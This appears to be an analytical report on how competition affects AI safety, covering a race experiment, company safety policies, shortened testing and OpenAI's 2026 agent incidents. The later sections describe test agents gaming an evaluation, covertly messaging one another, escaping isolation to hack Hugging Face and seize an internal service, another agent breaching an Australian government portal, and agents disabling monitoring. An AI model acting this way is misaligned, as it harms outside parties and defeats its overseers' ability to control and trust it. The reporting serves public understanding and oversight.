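While competitors in these models calculate their best choice, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people actually choose. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies in a technology race.

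In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

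Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the game, but only if they won or tied. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows what a player would earn on average with some strategies in a nine-round game.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival |
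|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

The collective action problem is severe in the 60 and 90 percent groups but absent in the 10 percent group, where two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the 90 percent group.

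### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Their attitude to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played.

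The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The lower risk may not explain the difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

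The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not predicted. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a simple regression, the odds were 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In a fuller version of the analysis, the odds were 1.9 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. A different analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gave a figure of 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution against reading the pattern as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

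The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only if both players had just chosen Safe, and this effect was significant only when the regression controlled for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without them). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

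The rules of the game may hide part of the effect. Choosing Unsafe is the only way to get ahead, so the player who is behind has always chosen it less often. Such players may be more cautious to begin with, which would offset any urge to catch up. The rules also guarantee that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, so this is not a finding about behaviour.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population that used four strategies: always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The simulation roughly reproduced the rates of Unsafe play in the three groups. This is only modest support for their explanation, because they chose the strategies after seeing the data and adjusted the amount of randomness to fit it.

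### From the game to AI companies

The experiment does not test the models' central idea, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in both models a catastrophe hurts everyone. The players were more like a company that rushes out a product and is ruined by lawsuits than one that endangers the world. People might be more careful if their choices could also hurt others, or less careful if a rival could ruin them anyway.

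The experiment also cannot show that competition made people reckless, because every participant had a rival and no comparison group played alone. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they did not vary it in the experiment.

Real companies have much more at stake than a few pounds, and their managers have months to decide and must answer to boards, customers and regulators. Even so, the tendency to copy an opponent probably applies outside the game, since people in many other experiments on repeated cooperation have behaved similarly. Players were also less likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had chosen Safe, which gives some support to the idea that one company's restraint can encourage another's.

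Players in the experiment could see each other's choices, risk and position after every round, whereas AI companies usually have to guess how much testing a rival has done. A company with the same tendency to copy could therefore cut its own tests because it wrongly believed a rival had done so.

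## Company safety rules and testing time under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that allow them to take fewer precautions if a rival is careless. In 2025 several companies also shortened their safety tests or published the results late. Competition probably contributed to this, but the same companies were automating their tests and releasing models more often, so it is hard to say how much. Competitors also copy each other's good practices, though mainly the cheaper ones.

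### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the company's precautions to how dangerous its models are. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping people with basic training to make a known biological weapon. The framework requires OpenAI to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

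The framework also has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote when it announced the new version in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then lower its safeguards only if:

- this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
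- OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change;
- its safeguards remained more protective than the other developer's, and it shared information to support this claim.

The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the amount one company adds to an existing danger. If a rival's model without safeguards will help anyone make a pathogen, a terrorist refused by OpenAI's model can use the rival's instead, so OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm. This is reasonable for one company, but less so if several companies apply it. Suppose a careless developer creates a 5 percent chance of disaster, and four others each add half a percentage point by lowering their safeguards. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk to 7 percent.

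The condition about staying more protective would stop two companies with this clause from repeatedly lowering each other's safeguards, because neither could go below the careless company's level. But that company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

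To use the clause properly, OpenAI would need to know what safeguards its rival has, and companies keep many of these secret. A less noticeable provision requires less information. When OpenAI's safety committee decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, using public evidence about how those companies protect them. Rivals' behaviour can therefore influence a decision without OpenAI having to announce that it did.

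In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law. The company said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's policy before and after 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic specified that if a model needed stronger safeguards and the company could not provide even temporary substitutes, it would withdraw the model from users, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training equally or more capable models until its security was good enough.

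But a footnote already contained an exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add only a little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. This exception was looser than OpenAI's, since Anthropic could act before the rival had passed the threshold and did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

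In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its pledge to pause. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do.

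The new policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
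| A competitor has a better precaution | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly more, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut precautions is greatest. Anthropic writes that it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to pausing.

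The promises also depend on what Anthropic knows. Suppose four competitors are about to build highly capable models, and Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each of them is careful. If these judgments are independent, it is only 66 percent sure that all four are (0.9⁴), which is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Ignorance of rivals' progress therefore weakens the promises, because Anthropic has no obligation to delay if it cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are.

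These conditions may soon matter. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

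When Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, it also promised to disclose more. It now publishes regular risk reports and aims to have outsiders review them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the August 2026 report with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact private information from the review, and METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic justified the policy revision by competition, but in this respect the revision has increased what outsiders know.

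Competition was only one reason for the revision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly, but argues that the change broke promises people had relied on and so made coordination between companies harder. This is a serious problem if companies will be careful only when they trust their rivals to be careful too.

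Google DeepMind had reserved a similar freedom in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. Unlike OpenAI, it attached no conditions to this warning.

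### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3. Eight people familiar with the process said the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

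Other cases from 2025 involve late or missing safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March but did not publish its model card, a summary of the model and its test results, until 16 April. Google said the March release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

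A developer that publishes a document late may still have run all its tests. Google may have known in March everything it published in April, in which case only outsiders lacked the information. Shortening the tests is potentially worse, because the developer itself may then know less about its model.

### Less testing or faster testing

A shorter schedule can mean fewer tests or quicker ones. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. When it wants more evidence, it runs what it calls deep dives, which include laboratory studies, attacks on the model by human experts, and evaluations by outsiders. The automated tests measure proxies for a dangerous capability. If a model scores below limits set in advance, OpenAI's safety committee can decide that it is not dangerous enough to need further action. OpenAI adopted this approach partly because it was releasing models more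 often, and it planned periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests were still measuring the right things.

Automating tests saves time without losing much knowledge if the tests cover the right dangers, but it is less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A quick set of tests written in advance might have missed them.

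Anthropic has reported better evidence that faster testing can work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. It had compared the system's results with those of bounties that ran between April and September. Anthropic was judging its own work, but it did compare the fast method with the slow one. If a company reports only how many days it has saved, outsiders can't tell whether its faster tests miss problems that the slower ones would have found.

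The number of days can also mislead in the opposite direction. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline because its staff were improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Testing less often may have produced better tests, but it also gave models more time to change between them. To limit that change, Anthropic still required new tests whenever its models advanced by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in computing power.

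### Whether competition was the cause

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that competition shortened the tests. The Financial Times's sources linked the shorter tests to OpenAI's hurry to keep its competitive edge, and some of them were in a good position to know. But other things also changed between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI attributes its more frequent releases to advances in reasoning, which can add capabilities with less training than before. A company that releases many small improvements needs less time to test each one than a company that makes a single large jump, even if it has no rivals.

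A researcher could separate these causes by comparing companies under different amounts of pressure, or by comparing one company's testing schedule before and after a rival's release. But there are too few public cases to do this, and companies rarely publish their schedules.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments took no further precautions, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With some practical precautions, their estimate fell below 10 percent.

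The survey is weak evidence that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, because its description of competitive dynamics already included that claim. The experts estimated how much harm this would do and did not test whether it happens.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's strategy as a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have told them, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

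Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real". Under his strategy, Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it is in front, but he concedes that being in front speeds up the whole field.

Some practices have clearly spread. After Anthropic published its policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced their own frameworks, and Mowshowitz, otherwise a critic, credits Anthropic with prompting them. OpenAI notes in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, adds in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws may be the most important effect, since they also bind companies that do not care about their reputation.

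The practices that spread were mostly procedures and reports, which outsiders can see and which burden a company much less than a delay would. In its own policy, Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's better precaution only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, and even then it does not necessarily promise to delay. The expensive promise to pause did not become an industry standard that Anthropic could rely on, and Anthropic gave it up. All three companies' policies came to include exceptions for when rivals are careless. It is unclear who influenced whom, but companies can copy such exceptions as easily as they copy precautions.

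Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. He also thinks that even its best practices are far from adequate. He points out that Amodei says a company in second place can still pull others toward better practices, though less strongly. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence is worth the acceleration that leading causes, and neither writer has measured the influence or the acceleration.

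### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company was moving technical staff to safety and security work, and building computing systems that would better protect its model weights from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused general release of new advanced models, and that the delay was a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

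If the account is accurate, this is evidence against the prediction that competitors always hurry. Anthropic gave up time without a promise that its rivals would do the same. It had also held back Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year, and Amodei thought that doing so had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models and had released two new ones on 9 November, shortly before its stock market debut. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

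Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The rise is not good evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy the shares by the end of that day.

The delay is hard to check, which also limits its effect on rivals. A company that would slow down if Anthropic did has to believe that Anthropic has slowed down. Outside evaluators with access to internal schedules could confirm the delay, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

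### What customers pay for

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that ordinary commercial competition already makes AI safer, because the pressure to release new models is also an incentive to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025. In Petri, one AI system holds realistic conversations with the model being tested, trying to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery, and another scores the result. Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models all improved on this measure during 2025, even as they became more capable.

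This argument is strongest for AI agents, because customers will often notice if an agent deletes their files or lies about what it did. Automated auditing also speeds up improvement, because developers can test a change immediately instead of waiting for complaints.

The 2025 trend does not show that competition caused the improvement. xAI competed in the same market but, as Rinehart notes, was an exception. The three companies that improved may have done so because their staff cared about alignment or because better tools became available. A falling score can also exaggerate the improvement if developers train models to do well on the test, or if the models detect that they are being tested. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

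Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against disasters that are rare and mostly harm other people. Suppose an AI agent makes an ordinary mistake in one task out of a hundred, and each mistake costs the customer $50. Over a thousand tasks, the customer would pay up to $500 for an agent that never made such mistakes. Suppose also that one task in a trillion causes a disaster that costs the world $100 billion, including $1 million for this customer. Preventing such disasters would be worth $100 per thousand tasks to the world, but only a tenth of a cent to the customer.

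Some safeguards make the product worse for its buyers. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons will sometimes block legitimate biologists. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to choose the temporary safeguards that changed the customer's experience least, provided they were safe enough. This is a sensible rule, but the company would not need it if customers wanted the strictest safeguards available. Large business customers may care somewhat more about safety, because a scandal involving their supplier could damage them, but they would still bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

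Employees can supply some of the pressure that customers do not. A researcher who fears a catastrophe can refuse to work for a company that ignores the danger, even if its customers would never notice. This makes Amodei's argument about recruitment more relevant to rare disasters than Rinehart's argument about products, although it rests mainly on the recollections of an executive with an interest in the conclusion. The argument also works only if job applicants know which companies are careful, and they see little more of a company's internal testing than its customers do.

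## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until nine days after the attack began, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack. Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government website in June, but OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell the government until September. Weak monitoring and poor communication inside OpenAI explain much of this, and there is less evidence that competition was to blame.

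### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model did most of this.

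Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

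On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity inside its own research systems. Investigators connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only after someone had alerted the FBI.

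### Earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

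In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Some people in the company therefore had important information that did not reach those who could act on it. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had a similar problem in 1949, when it repeated its forecast of a Soviet bomb after other parts of the government had detected the test.

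OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the tests closely. It already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not during these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring after learning from the incident. Running a model without safeguards is a reasonable way to measure its abilities, but a monitor that only observes need not distort the measurement. By not using one here, OpenAI gave up the safety margin of a second layer of protection and relied on isolation.

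### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe six days of work at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until the findings were published on 26 August, the public had believed only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

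The investigators also concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

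METR's investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators did not examine the incidents in May or how OpenAI had responded. They could therefore establish what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand comes from OpenAI. The company could also redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they point out.

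They also admit that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. But OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out gaps.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach took place on 19 June, while an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. When one agency's website refused it access to data, the agent turned to another agency's portal, which publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It retrieved files from the portal that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

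Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. Staff did not see it until the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

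The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. The table gives Australian dates for the Medicare breach.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the breach | 16 July | 24 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

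OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days, an example of a developer not knowing what its own systems were doing. It then knew about the breach for 29 days before the Australian government did. OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have warned the agency while it checked, since the website might still have been vulnerable. On 26 August, two weeks after recording the breach, OpenAI published a long blog post about Hugging Face that did not mention Australia.

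The government's own systems had failed to detect the agent, and Albanese said that investigators would ask why, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, publicly discussed the attack on Hugging Face on 24 July, it did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

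OpenAI had also kept quiet about its agents hijacking a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company disclosed six further incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's legal complaint. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

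### Two pauses

On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller ones continued.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Since that level calls for safeguards even during development, OpenAI's own rules may have required it to slow down.

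OpenAI's second, more complete pause came after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

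OpenAI paused both times, for about 25 days in total, without a promise that its rivals would stop too. This shows that a leading company can pause for a few weeks, but not that it could pause for long. A company with a three-month lead would lose roughly a quarter of it by stopping all work for 25 days, and a company level with its rivals would fall behind immediately.

OpenAI continued some of its work and kept selling its products. It launched GPT-6 Astra between the pauses, and demand was so high that it temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI wrote that its safety measures had caused significant costs and delays in its research but gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much ground it lost to competitors.

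OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. By 19 July its agents had gained full control of one of its own research clusters, and a company would want to fix that security problem even if it had no rivals. A danger that mostly threatened other people would better test whether it would stop despite competition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a pause with its competitors, which suggests that he saw limits to what it could do alone.

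### The November rules

On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described this as an aspiration. On 18 November it published a fuller set of rules, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its main measures are:

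- Frontier models train without live internet access.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- OpenAI monitors all internal use of models that involves tools.
- Staff prepare safety cases, and must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

The company expects the stronger evidence it now requires to slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

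On 27 June, the staff who could have stopped the run decided not to, so a faster off switch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI introduced a rule that deals with this more directly. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rules still depend heavily on monitoring, especially once staff begin using a model, because staff can then give it access to the internet, the company's code and internal messages. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

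### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

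OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

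Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could reduce the flow of information to evaluators such as METR, which had relied on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and collect data. Employees who see colleagues lose their jobs and do not know exactly why have no clear rule about what to tell an evaluator, so their safest course is to say less.

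Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The restriction matters because conversations with staff may be the quickest way to learn about a problem that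 nobody has written down.

### Competition or ordinary error

The best evidence that speed contributed to the incidents comes from an OpenAI memo reported by WIRED. In it, Mark Chen, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, and as a result had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". OpenAI's own timeline shows poor coordination between May and July. But Chen was explaining a change of management, not the Hugging Face attack, and a company can speed up because its technology is improving, not only because it fears its rivals.

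California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on his claim. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified.

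Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their agents entered outside systems. Competition may still be a cause, because these companies are in the same race as OpenAI. All four may have skipped the same precautions, or they may have found the same technology hard to control.

Ordinary error can explain most of the events. The agents used previously unknown flaws, the test unintentionally included impossible tasks, and one team did not pass on what it had seen. Large organisations often handle warnings badly even without competitive pressure. Services Australia, which was not racing anyone, missed the breach, left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half, and took days to inform the prime minister's office.

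Two of OpenAI's decisions are harder to explain as accidents. It resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and it ran those tests without monitors it was already using elsewhere. Monitoring uses extra computing power, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to skip some of it. But OpenAI may simply have thought its repairs were sufficient and the tests were secure. It has published when its staff made these decisions but not why, though the California lawsuit could reveal their reasons.

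Competition had a clearer effect on what outsiders learned afterwards. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim, to protect its intellectual property. They had to paraphrase others, so readers outside OpenAI cannot check those passages.

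## Unreleased models and what outsiders know

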